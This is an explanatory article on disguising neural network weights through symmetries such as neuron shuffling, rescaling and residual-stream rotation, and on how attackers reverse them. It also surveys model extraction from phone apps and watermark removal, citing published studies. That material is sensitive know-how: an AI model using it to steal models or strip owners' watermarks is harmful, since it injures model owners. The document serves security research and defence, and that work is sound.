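# Disguising neural network weights and architecture by heuristic transformations, and how the disguises are undone

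## What does it mean to disguise a neural network, and from whom?

Neural network obfuscation changes a network's weights or structure to make it harder to understand or reuse, while ensuring that it can still produce its correct outputs. Developers use it when a network has to run on machines they do not control, such as a customer's phone, a car or another company's server. The adversary is usually the owner of such a machine, who can open the model file and watch the program run. The disguises are mostly simple algebra, such as shuffling neurons, rescaling weights, adding neurons that do nothing or splitting one layer into several, and attackers undo many of them with the same algebra.

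### A network small enough to write down

A neural network is a function built from simple steps, with numbers inside it that training has set. Take one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the middle and one output. Each middle neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one alone. With weights picked for illustration:

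h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ + 2h₂ − 4

For the inputs (3, 1), the two sums are 6 and −3. ReLU turns them into 6 and 0, and the output is 2. For (1, 3), the sums are 0 and 1, and the output is −2. If a positive output stands for one label and a negative output for another, the network is a classifier.

Neurons that work side by side form a layer. Engineers collect a layer's weights in a matrix W and its biases in a vector b, so the whole network becomes y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. It has six weights and three biases, and people often call all nine numbers "the weights". The architecture specifies the number of layers, their type and width, how they connect, and which activation each one uses. Production networks have millions or billions of weights, but a model file still contains the same two things, an architecture and a long list of numbers.

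Other lists of numbers compute the same function. For example, swapping the order of the two middle neurons, along with their connections, changes the file but leaves every output the same. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input. Many disguises start from a symmetry, which is a change to the weights that leaves the network functionally equivalent to the original.

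### What the owner of the device can read

A model in the developer's own data centre is fairly safe from inspection, because users only send inputs and receive answers. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, lists privacy, shorter delays and the ability to work offline as reasons to run the model on the user's phone instead. The developer also saves on servers, since the phone does the computing. In health care and finance, developers may have no choice, because regulation typically limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*). A hospital bound by such rules can run the vendor's model on its own machines, but the model is then open to inspection there, as it would be in a phone app.

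The problem is white-box access, the ability to read everything that a device stores and computes outside protected hardware. On Android, getting this access takes little skill. An app is an archive that a free tool called Apktool can unpack. The attacker then looks for files with extensions such as .tflite, the format of Google's TensorFlow Lite. If the developer has encrypted the model, the attacker installs the app on their own phone, starts the feature that uses the model, and copies the decrypted version from memory with Frida, a tool that inserts code into running programs.

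Encryption does not protect a network in use, because the network must be decrypted before it can run. The main reason to disguise a network is that it can run while still disguised.

### How apps protect their models in practice

Most of the protection that researchers have counted is encryption, and many apps do not use it. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) found models in 1,468 of 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. Of those 1,468 apps, 602 (41%) stored their models as plain files. The researchers counted a model as protected only if its bytes looked almost perfectly random, the usual sign of encryption. They then tried to copy encrypted models from memory and succeeded for two thirds of the encrypted-model apps they analysed, according to slides from their conference talk. Many apps license the same model from the same supplier, so 18 extracted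 models affected 347 apps.

A newer count looks worse. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) crawled 63,121 apps on Google Play and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models. Of those models, 1,345 were in plaintext and 21 were encrypted. The two studies don't establish a trend, because the later one covers a single store and a single format. It also found models partly by file name, so it could miss apps that encrypt their models and give the files uninformative names. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention. Still, a much larger sweep points the same way. *LLMAID* (2025) reports 56,682 AI apps among more than seven million on Android and concludes that developers did not protect the models carefully.

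Apple's platform had a better reputation for protecting models. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) found 1,883 models in 334 of 2,907 apps, and they described models in Apple's own Core ML format as grey boxes whose trained weights are not shared with third parties. In November 2026, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 Core ML artifacts from Apple's operating systems and found plaintext weights in 368. They did not show that the rest were encrypted, since some used formats that the automatic scan could not interpret. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary developers because these models belong to the system, not to third-party apps.

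It is much less clear how many shipped models are disguised. *SoK*, a survey of model theft (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), cites a 2019 study that extracted 211 models and classed 39.2% of them as obfuscated. But obfuscation can be very shallow. Sun and colleagues mention apps that scrambled only the descriptive text in the model file, which they did not count as protected. The share of models with altered weights or layers was probably well below 39%.

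### With and without protected hardware

How much a disguise can achieve depends on how much of the network the attacker holds. In the standalone setting, the developer disguises the whole model and ships all of it, so the attacker has everything the network needs to run. VeilNN, a scheme from October 2026, works in this setting. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, its designers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), assume that an attacker unpacks the app and obtains white-box access. They want to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong answer. When every phone runs the same network, an adversarial example that works on one phone works on all of them. VeilNN gives each user a complete, working model in a different disguise, so that an attack developed on one is less likely to work on the others. The designers report an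 average defence success of 49.19% across four types of attack.

In the trusted execution environment (TEE) setting, part of the secret is kept on the device but out of the owner's reach. A TEE is a part of a processor with its own region of memory, which the hardware prevents all outside programs, including the operating system, from accessing. A program inside can take an input, compute with secret numbers and return a result. Someone with full control of the rest of the phone sees the input and the result. Phones usually use Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a "secure world" and a "normal world". Intel's SGX plays a similar role on servers. The developer can deliver the secret encrypted so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

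Running a whole network inside a TEE has been difficult because, as Nayan and colleagues found, TEEs are usually short of memory and slow at running models. The graphics processors (GPUs) that make networks fast normally sit outside the protected area, and 797 of the 1,468 apps with models in the 2020 sample used one. These obstacles are shrinking. TZ-LLM, described in the survey by Huang and colleagues, runs a language model under TrustZone's protection with help from the phone's AI accelerator. It lengthens the wait for the first piece of output by 5.2–28.3% and slows the rest by 1.3–4.9%. But such systems need the chip, operating system and AI framework to work together, and Huang and colleagues found no widely adopted tools for this. In many designs, therefore, the TEE holds only a small secret, while the GPU does the heavy arithmetic on disguised weights and the TEE corrects the results.

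### What would count as success for an attacker

Attackers have different goals, and a defence can block one without hindering another. The most demanding goal is to recover the exact original weights, which for the small network above means the nine numbers in their original order and at their original scale. Few thieves need this, but it matters to someone who wants to compare the weights number by number with another file, for instance to show that the developer started from a public model.

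Weights that equal the originals up to a symmetry are nearly as useful to an attacker as the originals. For example, swapping the middle neurons of the small network doesn't change the function it computes, and the attacker can still study the network, shrink it or train it further. In the standalone setting, if a disguise only shuffles or rescales the weights, the attacker has such a version as soon as they open the shipped file. To hide more than order and scale, the developer has to add material, such as extra neurons or false layers, that the attacker must recognise and remove.

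An attacker's least demanding goal is a surrogate model, a working copy that matches the victim model (the protected one) well enough for the attacker's purpose. The attacker may not need the exposed weights to build one. Nayan and colleagues describe a long line of attacks that send inputs to a model, record the outputs and train a substitute on the input-output pairs. The accuracy an attacker reaches without using the exposed weights is the black-box baseline. A disguise gets no credit for limiting the attacker to this baseline, since hiding the weights completely would have done the same.

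What counts as "well enough" also depends on the attacker's goal. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. A competitor who wants a product of similar quality may not mind this, but someone who builds adversarial examples on the surrogate to fool the victim has more reason to want the two models to agree, even on the victim's errors.

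### The limit of a disguise that runs alone

If a disguised network runs by itself and gives the right answers, an attacker can copy the file into another app and use it without understanding a single layer. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2020 that obfuscation may make a model harder to understand but "does not prevent the attacker from reusing it at all". Huang and colleagues add in their 2026 survey that an attacker can also try to recover what the scheme hid. The hidden weights and layers must still combine into the original function whenever a legitimate user runs the model, and the running program exposes states from which an attacker can work backwards.

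One fair objection is that a stolen file is not always ready for use, because the thief must also find out how to prepare the inputs and what the output numbers mean. Nayan and colleagues stress this difficulty, which does slow an attacker down. But the app contains the code that prepares the inputs and reads the outputs, and a tool called DeMistify extracts and reuses models and the services around them from apps at scale.

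A developer could also make the network depend on a key, as MMGuard does. It adds inputs to selected layers and derives the right key from signatures that belong to the app and its owner, so a model copied without the key gives poor predictions. But the app generates the key on the attacker's own phone, and without protected hardware the attacker can read the key or alter the code that checks it. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the exposed part of the network does not have to work on its own. NNSplitter, for example, keeps the secrets for just 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware, and the accuracy of the exposed remainder falls to 10%.

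A standalone disguise can therefore protect, at most, the design, the ability to modify the model, or evidence of where it came from. The design is worth hiding when a company has found a better architecture and does not want competitors to learn from it.

Modification covers further training, shrinking the network for other hardware and planting hidden behaviour. The file format does little to prevent it. TensorFlow Lite files are officially read-only and closed to training, but Huang and colleagues, in the THEMIS study, rebuilt them in writable form, changed chosen weights and put them back into working apps. They succeeded with 327 of 403 apps, and rebuilding a model of up to 30 MB took under 20 seconds on average. The remaining difficulty for an attacker is knowing which of the many weights to change, and a good disguise could make that harder.

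An owner can hide a watermark, a deliberate pattern that identifies the model, in its weights. Disguising the weights may keep a thief from finding the watermark, but a thief can also disguise a stolen copy so that the owner no longer finds the watermark where it should be. A watermark that the owner reads from the model's answers survives the thief's disguise, provided that the disguise leaves those answers unchanged.

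## Which changes to the weights leave a network's behaviour unchanged?

A ReLU network's outputs stay the same if the neurons in a layer are reordered, or if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. Such changes are called symmetries. Networks with other activation functions have slightly different symmetries, and transformers, the networks behind language models, have a much larger set of them. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, a network of a given shape has no other symmetries. To disguise such a network further, a developer has to change its architecture or its outputs.

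### Reordering and rescaling neurons

In the formula from the previous section, y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, each row of W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. To reorder the neurons, the developer uses a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere:

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹

ReLU acts on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before or after applying it gives the same result: ReLU(Pz) = P ReLU(z). The next layer therefore computes W₂P⁻¹P ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where P⁻¹ and P cancel. The same holds for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. If the developer forgot to reorder the columns of W₂, the neurons' outputs would be multiplied by the wrong weights and the network's function would change.

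Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive number c. The developer can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. In the small network of the previous section, the first neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and has an outgoing weight of 1. With c = 10, it computes ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂ + 10) and has an outgoing weight of 0.1. For the inputs (3, 1) it now produces 60 instead of 6, and the outgoing weight turns the 60 back into 6. A negative c doesn't work. With c = −1, the neuron's sum for the same inputs would be −6, and ReLU would replace it with zero.

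Each neuron can have its own c. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, collect these numbers in a diagonal matrix M, and the two changes together become

W₁ → MPW₁, b₁ → MPb₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹M⁻¹

In a deeper network, the developer can choose a separate M and P for each hidden layer. Convolutional networks have the same symmetries, except that they apply to whole channels instead of single neurons. These changes leave the output identical in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a real processor can alter its last digits.

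### When order and signs are the only freedom

Older networks often use tanh, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1. Rescaling doesn't preserve the network's behaviour with tanh because the curve flattens out. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the developer can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. A layer of h neurons has 2ʰ choices of sign and h! orders.

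Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked in 1990 which other changes preserve a network's function. As Phuong and Lampert recount, Chen and colleagues showed in 1993 that, for tanh networks, any smooth change that preserves the function for every set of weights is a combination of reordering and sign flips. This leaves open whether a particular network has extra symmetries.

Héctor Sussmann had already settled that question in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the result for a network with one input and one output,

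f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

Such a network is reducible, meaning that fewer neurons could compute the same function, in exactly three cases:

- A neuron has an outgoing weight of zero (aᵢ = 0), so it contributes nothing.
- A neuron has an incoming weight of zero (bᵢ = 0). It then produces the constant aᵢ tanh(cᵢ), which the output bias d can absorb.
- Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, or the same with both signs flipped. One neuron can replace them, with the sum or difference of their outgoing weights.

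Sussmann proved that if two irreducible networks compute the same function, they differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. Randomly drawn weights have probability zero of falling into any of the three cases that make a network reducible, so almost every network of this type is irreducible. But a developer can make a network reducible on purpose by adding dummy neurons that contribute nothing to the output. The weights can then be changed in more ways without affecting what the network computes. For example, if two neurons share their incoming weights and bias, and their outgoing weights are 3 and 5, the developer can change these to 2 and 6, or to 100 and −92, since only the sum matters.

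*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) covers tanh networks with several hidden layers, under stricter conditions. No weight or bias can be zero, no two biases in a layer can have the same absolute value, and certain ratios between weights cannot be simple fractions. If two networks meet these conditions and always give the same output, they have the same number of layers and neurons and are the same up to order and signs. To disguise the depth of such a network by swapping it for another tanh network, a developer therefore has to use one that violates the conditions, for instance with zero weights or duplicate neurons, which may be visible in the file.

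### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

ReLU is harder to analyse because it turns every negative number into zero. The proofs rely on the geometry of the network's output, which consists of flat pieces that meet at folds. A fold appears where a neuron switches on or off. In the small network, the first neuron switches where 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0. Anyone who finds this line learns the numbers 2, −1 and 1 up to a common factor, which is the same freedom that rescaling leaves. Folds from later layers bend where they cross folds from earlier layers, so with enough crossings, one can work out which layer each fold came from.

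Phuong and Lampert used this to prove a uniqueness theorem for architectures that never get wider from one layer to the next, with at least two neurons in every hidden layer and a single output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. The theorem compares this network only with "general" networks of the same shape, which include almost all networks but exclude degenerate cases such as zero weights or neurons that exactly cancel. The more serious limit is that the theorem guarantees this property only for some network of each shape, so a developer's own network may lack it. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) instead gives conditions on individual networks. If two networks of the same shape meet these conditions and give the same outputs on a suitable set of inputs,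 their weights are the same up to reordering and rescaling.

Any further symmetry of a ReLU network is a hidden symmetry. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has none. But for every architecture with a hidden layer, the settings that do have hidden symmetries also fill a positive volume, so they are not rare exceptions as in tanh networks. The researchers describe four ways in which hidden symmetries arise:

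- A neuron never switches on, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in neighbouring layers are never on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later ReLU sets a region to zero and erases the details that earlier layers computed there.
- All the vectors that reach a neuron lie in a flat subspace, so the neuron's weights can change in directions that these vectors never test.

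To find out how common this is, they drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures. For each setting, they estimated how many independent ways there are to alter the function by slightly changing the weights. A number below the theoretical maximum indicates hidden symmetries. In networks with four layers, 25% of the settings reached the maximum at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With six layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. These networks were tiny and untrained, and they had as many inputs as neurons in each hidden layer. When they kept the input at five numbers and widened only the hidden layers, the share of settings that reached the maximum fell slightly instead of rising. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many hidden symmetries a large trained network has.

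*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, May 2026) removed most of the restrictions on architecture. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, some region of weight settings has only the two basic symmetries. The maximum number of independent ways to alter the function is therefore the number of weights and biases minus one for each hidden neuron, because each hidden neuron's scale is arbitrary. For the small network, this is 9 − 2 = 7.

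They also found that Sussmann's link between irreducibility and uniqueness does not hold for deep ReLU networks. Some of these networks need every neuron, yet their weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. An attacker who sorts and rescales the neurons of two such networks into a standard (canonical) form may not notice that they compute the same function.

Hidden symmetries are probably a small obstacle to an attacker who has the model file. They limit what someone can infer about the weights from the function alone, but this attacker only has to undo the developer's changes. If the developer only reordered and rescaled the weights, the attacker can ignore the network's other symmetries.

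### Transformers allow whole matrices

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, and its layers add their results to that vector one after another. The running total is known as the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer contains several heads, and a head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to decide how much of each value to collect. If the rows of X are the token vectors and d is the width of the head, one head computes

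softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) X W_V W_Oᵀ

Softmax turns the comparison scores into proportions that add up to one. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and W_O writes the result back to the residual stream.

Nothing non-linear happens between W_Q and W_K, so the head depends only on their product. The developer can pick any invertible matrix S and change

W_Q → W_Q S, W_K → W_K (S⁻¹)ᵀ

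In an attention head, the developer can replace W_Q with W_Q S and W_Kᵀ with S⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, where S is any invertible matrix. The product becomes W_Q S S⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, and S cancels. A second invertible matrix T can go between W_V and W_O in the same way. Rescaling a ReLU neuron involves one free number, but in a head of width 64, S and T each have 4,096. The developer can also reorder the heads, because the layer adds up their results.

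This is still a small part of an attention layer. In a model of width 768 with 12 heads of width 64, each head has 196,608 weights, and S and T account for 8,192 of them, or about 4%. With h heads the share is 1/(2h), so half of a layer with one full-width head would be redundant. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also attributes the lower redundancy to having several heads, and estimates that about 90% of the parameters "have 'meaning'" in some plain multi-head networks.

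Recent theorems show that a single attention layer has no other symmetries under mild conditions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 result that requires each weight matrix to have the highest rank its shape allows and no two heads to have the same product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Almost all weight settings meet both conditions. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and the choice of S and T for each head. The condition on the products is necessary because, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out, one head can be split into two that have the same query-key product and produce shares α and 1 − α of the original output.

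Many current models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The heads in a group must then share one S and one T, since a change to the common key matrix has to cancel against every query matrix in the group. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, September 2026) proved that, under the same two conditions, these are the only function-preserving changes close to a given set of weights.

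How a model encodes word order matters more. Early transformers add a position vector to each token's vector before attention, which leaves all the symmetries in place. Most recent models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation R between the query and key weights, so the product becomes W_Q S R S⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, and S cancels only if S R = R S for every rotation R that RoPE uses.

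Tran and colleagues proved that this restricts S to separate 2×2 blocks of the form

[ a −b ]
[ b  a ]

where a and b are not both zero. Each block rotates a pair of numbers and stretches or shrinks it. A head of width 64 has 32 such blocks, so the free numbers between query and key fall from 4,096 to 64. The theorem again assumes matrices of full rank and heads that differ from one another. RoPE does not affect the values, so T can still be any invertible matrix. If a developer disguises the queries and keys of a RoPE model with an arbitrary S, the model stops working correctly.

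Transformers also contain feed-forward layers, where the developer can reorder neurons as in any other network. Rescaling works for ReLU but not for GELU, a smoother activation function that many language models use. Gated feed-forward layers compute (σ(XW₁) ∘ XW₂)W₃, where σ is the activation function and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The XW₂ branch has no activation function, so the developer can multiply a column of W₂ by any non-zero number, even a negative one, and divide the matching row of W₃ by it.

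### Rotating the residual stream

The largest symmetry of a transformer involves every layer at once. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating the whole residual stream need not change the model's output. They used this to compress models. After a suitable rotation, they could remove up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, a large open language model, and keep 99% of its performance on test tasks.

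They prove this by following a token's vector x through the network. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.

1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which supplies the first vector for each token, by Q. The stream now carries xQ instead of x.
2. Before each layer, the network applies RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length (up to a constant). The length of xQ equals that of x, so the result is the old result times Q.
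3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the left. Since QQᵀ is the identity, the layer's interior receives exactly the same numbers as before.
4. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the right, and rotate its output bias to match. The layer then adds a rotated result to a rotated stream.
5. Multiply the final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, by Qᵀ on the left to undo the rotation.

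Every layer must use the same Q because all layers add to one stream. For a model of width 768, a rotation has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters. An invertible matrix that is not orthogonal would have more, but it would change the lengths of vectors and therefore the output of RMSNorm.

In real models, RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which the developer has to move into the next weight matrices before rotating. Older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each of them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by moving the subtraction into the preceding weights, after which the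 model can use RMSNorm.

A user who sees only a model's answers cannot tell which rotation is in use. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this to show that some of a model's weights cannot be recovered exactly from its outputs. The symmetries can also be combined. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which proposes using them to protect privacy when a model runs, proves that a transformer block still works correctly with a rotated stream, orthogonal matrices inside attention and reordered feed-forward neurons all at once.

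No one has proved that a complete transformer has no further symmetries. Tran and colleagues know of no full account across the layers of a deep model, and *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists the uniqueness of weights in deep attention networks as an open problem. Nguyen and Montúfar can extend their single-layer results to a whole network only if any two equivalent networks must also be equivalent layer by layer. Rotating the residual stream violates this condition because it changes the vectors that every layer receives and returns but leaves the model's output the same.

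### Why 768! orders are not a measure of secrecy

A hidden layer of 768 neurons has 768! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(768!) ≈ 6,259 bits. Modern encryption keys usually have 128 or 256 bits, so a shuffled layer might appear far more secure than an encrypted file.

But the length of a key matters only if the attacker needs the key and has no faster way to find it than trying the possibilities. An attacker can run, study or retrain a shuffled network without knowing the original order (see the previous section).

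To compare the disguised network with another copy, the attacker must match their neurons, but this doesn't require trying all 768! orders. If the developer has only shuffled the layer, and no two biases are equal, sorting both copies by bias puts matching neurons in the same position. Sorting 768 numbers takes fewer than 8,000 comparisons. Simple substitution ciphers, which replace each letter of the alphabet with another, have the same weakness. They have 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits, but people can solve them with pencil and paper because each substitute letter appears as often as the letter it replaces.

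The same is true of attention heads. To match the heads of two models, Tran and colleagues compare the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_Oᵀ, which S and T leave unchanged, and then run a standard assignment algorithm. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of heads. For 12 heads the cube is 1,728, while the number of possible orders is about 479 million. They tested the method on layers trained separately from different starting points, where no perfect match exists. With four heads, the order it chose ranked between second and fifth on average among the 24 possible orders, measured by the loss of the combined model. A disguised copy should be easier to match, because the correct pairs have identical products up to rounding.

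Continuous symmetries make the count even less meaningful. In exact arithmetic, a ReLU neuron can be rescaled in infinitely many ways without changing the network's behaviour. An attacker can undo the developer's choice of scale by dividing the neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same length. There are also infinitely many choices of S and T, but they cancel when the attacker multiplies out the two products.

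Shuffling and rescaling work against software that expects particular weights in particular places. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a parallel study in which these two changes disrupted watermarks stored in a model's weights. The paper's own attack uses the same changes to hide dummy neurons. Rescaling gives them weights that look like those of real neurons, and shuffling scatters them through the layer.

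## How can shuffled and rescaled weights be put into a standard form?

An attacker can undo shuffling and rescaling without learning the order or factors the developer chose, by converting the weights to a canonical form. This is one standard version chosen from all the networks that a set of symmetries turns into one another. For a ReLU layer, the attacker scales each neuron's incoming weights to length one and sorts the neurons by a fixed rule. If the developer has placed a secret matrix between two linear steps, multiplying the steps together cancels it. Model owners use the same algebra to check whether a disguised model is a copy of theirs.

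### Scale first, then sort

The attacker starts with the hidden layer nearest the input and does the following for each layer in turn:

1. Compute the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.
2. Divide the neuron's incoming weights and bias by this length, and multiply its outgoing weights by it.
3. Sort the neurons by their first incoming weight, from smallest to largest. If two neurons tie, compare their second weights, and so on, ending with the bias. Biases and outgoing weights move with their neurons.

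Take two copies of a layer with two inputs, two neurons, one output and zero biases:

| Copy | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Length | Incoming after scaling | Outgoing after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 2 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 |
| A | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | (1, 0) | 5 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | 10 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 5 |
| B | (6, 8) | 1 | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 |

Before scaling, the two files have no weight in common at the same position. After scaling and sorting, both list the neuron (0.6, 0.8) with outgoing weight 10, followed by (1, 0) with outgoing weight 5. They are the same network, and both give 19 for the inputs (1, 1).

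The attacker has to scale before sorting because scale can affect the order. If the developer had multiplied (1, 0) by ten, it would come after (3, 4) instead of before it. The attacker also has to work from the first layer to the last, because sorting one layer rearranges the columns of the next layer's weight matrix. The order of the inputs is known because the app must send each pixel or measurement to the right place.

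An ordinary phone can do all this for a layer with 768 inputs, 768 neurons and 768 outputs in well under a second. Such a layer has about 1.2 million weights, so scaling takes a few million multiplications and divisions, and sorting adds little.

Researchers developed these steps for purposes unrelated to theft. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023), which studies the range of weights that training can produce, sorts neurons by their first weight because some layers have no biases. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) divides by the length of the incoming weights, as above, to prepare networks for a model that generates new ones. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) sorts by bias as a step in a proof.

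*Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) uses a different standard, choosing the scales that minimize the sum of a fixed power of the weights. If that power is two and the network has one hidden layer, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors end up the same length. The neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2 would then have length √10 on both sides. The attacker can use any of these standards, as long as they apply the same one to every copy.

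### Rounding and ties

Scaling by a power of two is normally exact on a computer, but scaling by other factors changes the last digits, so two copies in canonical form agree closely but not perfectly. If two neurons almost tie, a rounding error can reverse their order in one copy, and a position-by-position comparison would then show a large difference. An attacker who only wants a working model can ignore this, since either order works. Someone comparing copies can allow a small tolerance, as *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does when checking a restored network against the clean original.

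If two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases after scaling, the attacker can merge them. If a neuron's incoming weights are all zero, the attacker can't divide by their length and instead moves the neuron's constant output into the next layer's biases.

Ties are harder to deal with if the attacker wants to pair up the neurons of two copies without merging any. Suppose a network has two hidden layers, where all the neurons in the first have the same incoming weights and bias, all those in the second have the same bias and outgoing weights, and every weight between the layers is 0 or 1. The weights between the layers then describe a graph whose points are the neurons, with a line wherever there is a 1. Deciding whether two such networks are reorderings of each other means deciding whether their graphs are the same apart from the names of the points. This is the graph isomorphism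 problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

However, all the neurons in such a network's first layer compute the same number, so the attacker can merge them into one, which removes the difficulty. Trained networks rarely have exact ties, because training starts from random weights. Ties on a single weight are common in models that store each weight as one of 256 values, but the next few weights usually break them. If all 256 values were equally likely, a layer of 768 neurons would have about 1,150 pairs that tie on the first weight and only four or five that tie on the first two.

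### Why a secret matrix cancels

An attacker can cancel a secret invertible matrix S between the queries and keys of an attention head by multiplying out the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. This works even though S mixes the weights together, which seems like a better disguise than shuffling them.

To run the model efficiently, the attacker needs two narrow matrices again, and can get a standard pair from the singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD factors the product as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length one, and Σ contains non-negative numbers called singular values, from largest to smallest. In a head of width 64, at most 64 of them are above zero. The attacker keeps those and uses U√Σ for the queries and V√Σ for the keys. If the singular values all differ, only the sign of each pair of columns is left to choose, and the attacker can fix it by making the first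 non-zero entry in each column of U positive. The same method works for W_V and W_O.

In models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), the attacker cannot use this standard pair for the queries and keys, but the developer's S can only rotate and scale pairs of columns. The attacker scales each pair of query columns to a total length of one, then rotates it until the first row has a positive first entry and a zero second entry. The attacker applies the same rotation and the inverse scaling to the matching key columns.

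SVD also gives a standard form for a rotated residual stream. If the developer has rotated the table of token vectors from E to EQ, decomposing either table gives the same UΣ, again up to signs if the singular values are all different. The attacker rotates the stream so that the table becomes UΣ, and adjusts all the other layers to match.

Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEclipse*, place secret matrices between whole layers. Their tool is meant for a thief who wants to stop the owner from finding a watermark in stolen weights. Suppose a layer computes xA + b. DeepEclipse picks a random matrix H with more columns than rows and replaces the layer with two:

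x → x(AH), followed by z → zH⁻¹ + b

Since H isn't square, H⁻¹ stands for Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹, which still gives HH⁻¹ = I. For example, if A is the single weight 2 and H is (1, 2), the first new layer has the weights 2 and 4, and the second has 0.2 and 0.4. Their product is 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.4 = 2, the original weight.

The researchers tested this on eight watermarking schemes in a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the network's accuracy did not change. With five schemes, the owner could no longer extract any signature. With the other three, the signature match fell from at least 98% to between 19% and 51%.

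This works only if the owner follows the usual procedure and checks nothing else. Pegoraro and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who multiplies the two new matrices gets A back, in its original order and scale. They suggest hiding the split by choosing H so that AH has only positive entries and putting a ReLU between the new layers. If the inputs are never negative, this ReLU has no effect. But a large matrix with no negative weights is suspicious, because trained layers normally have weights of both signs.

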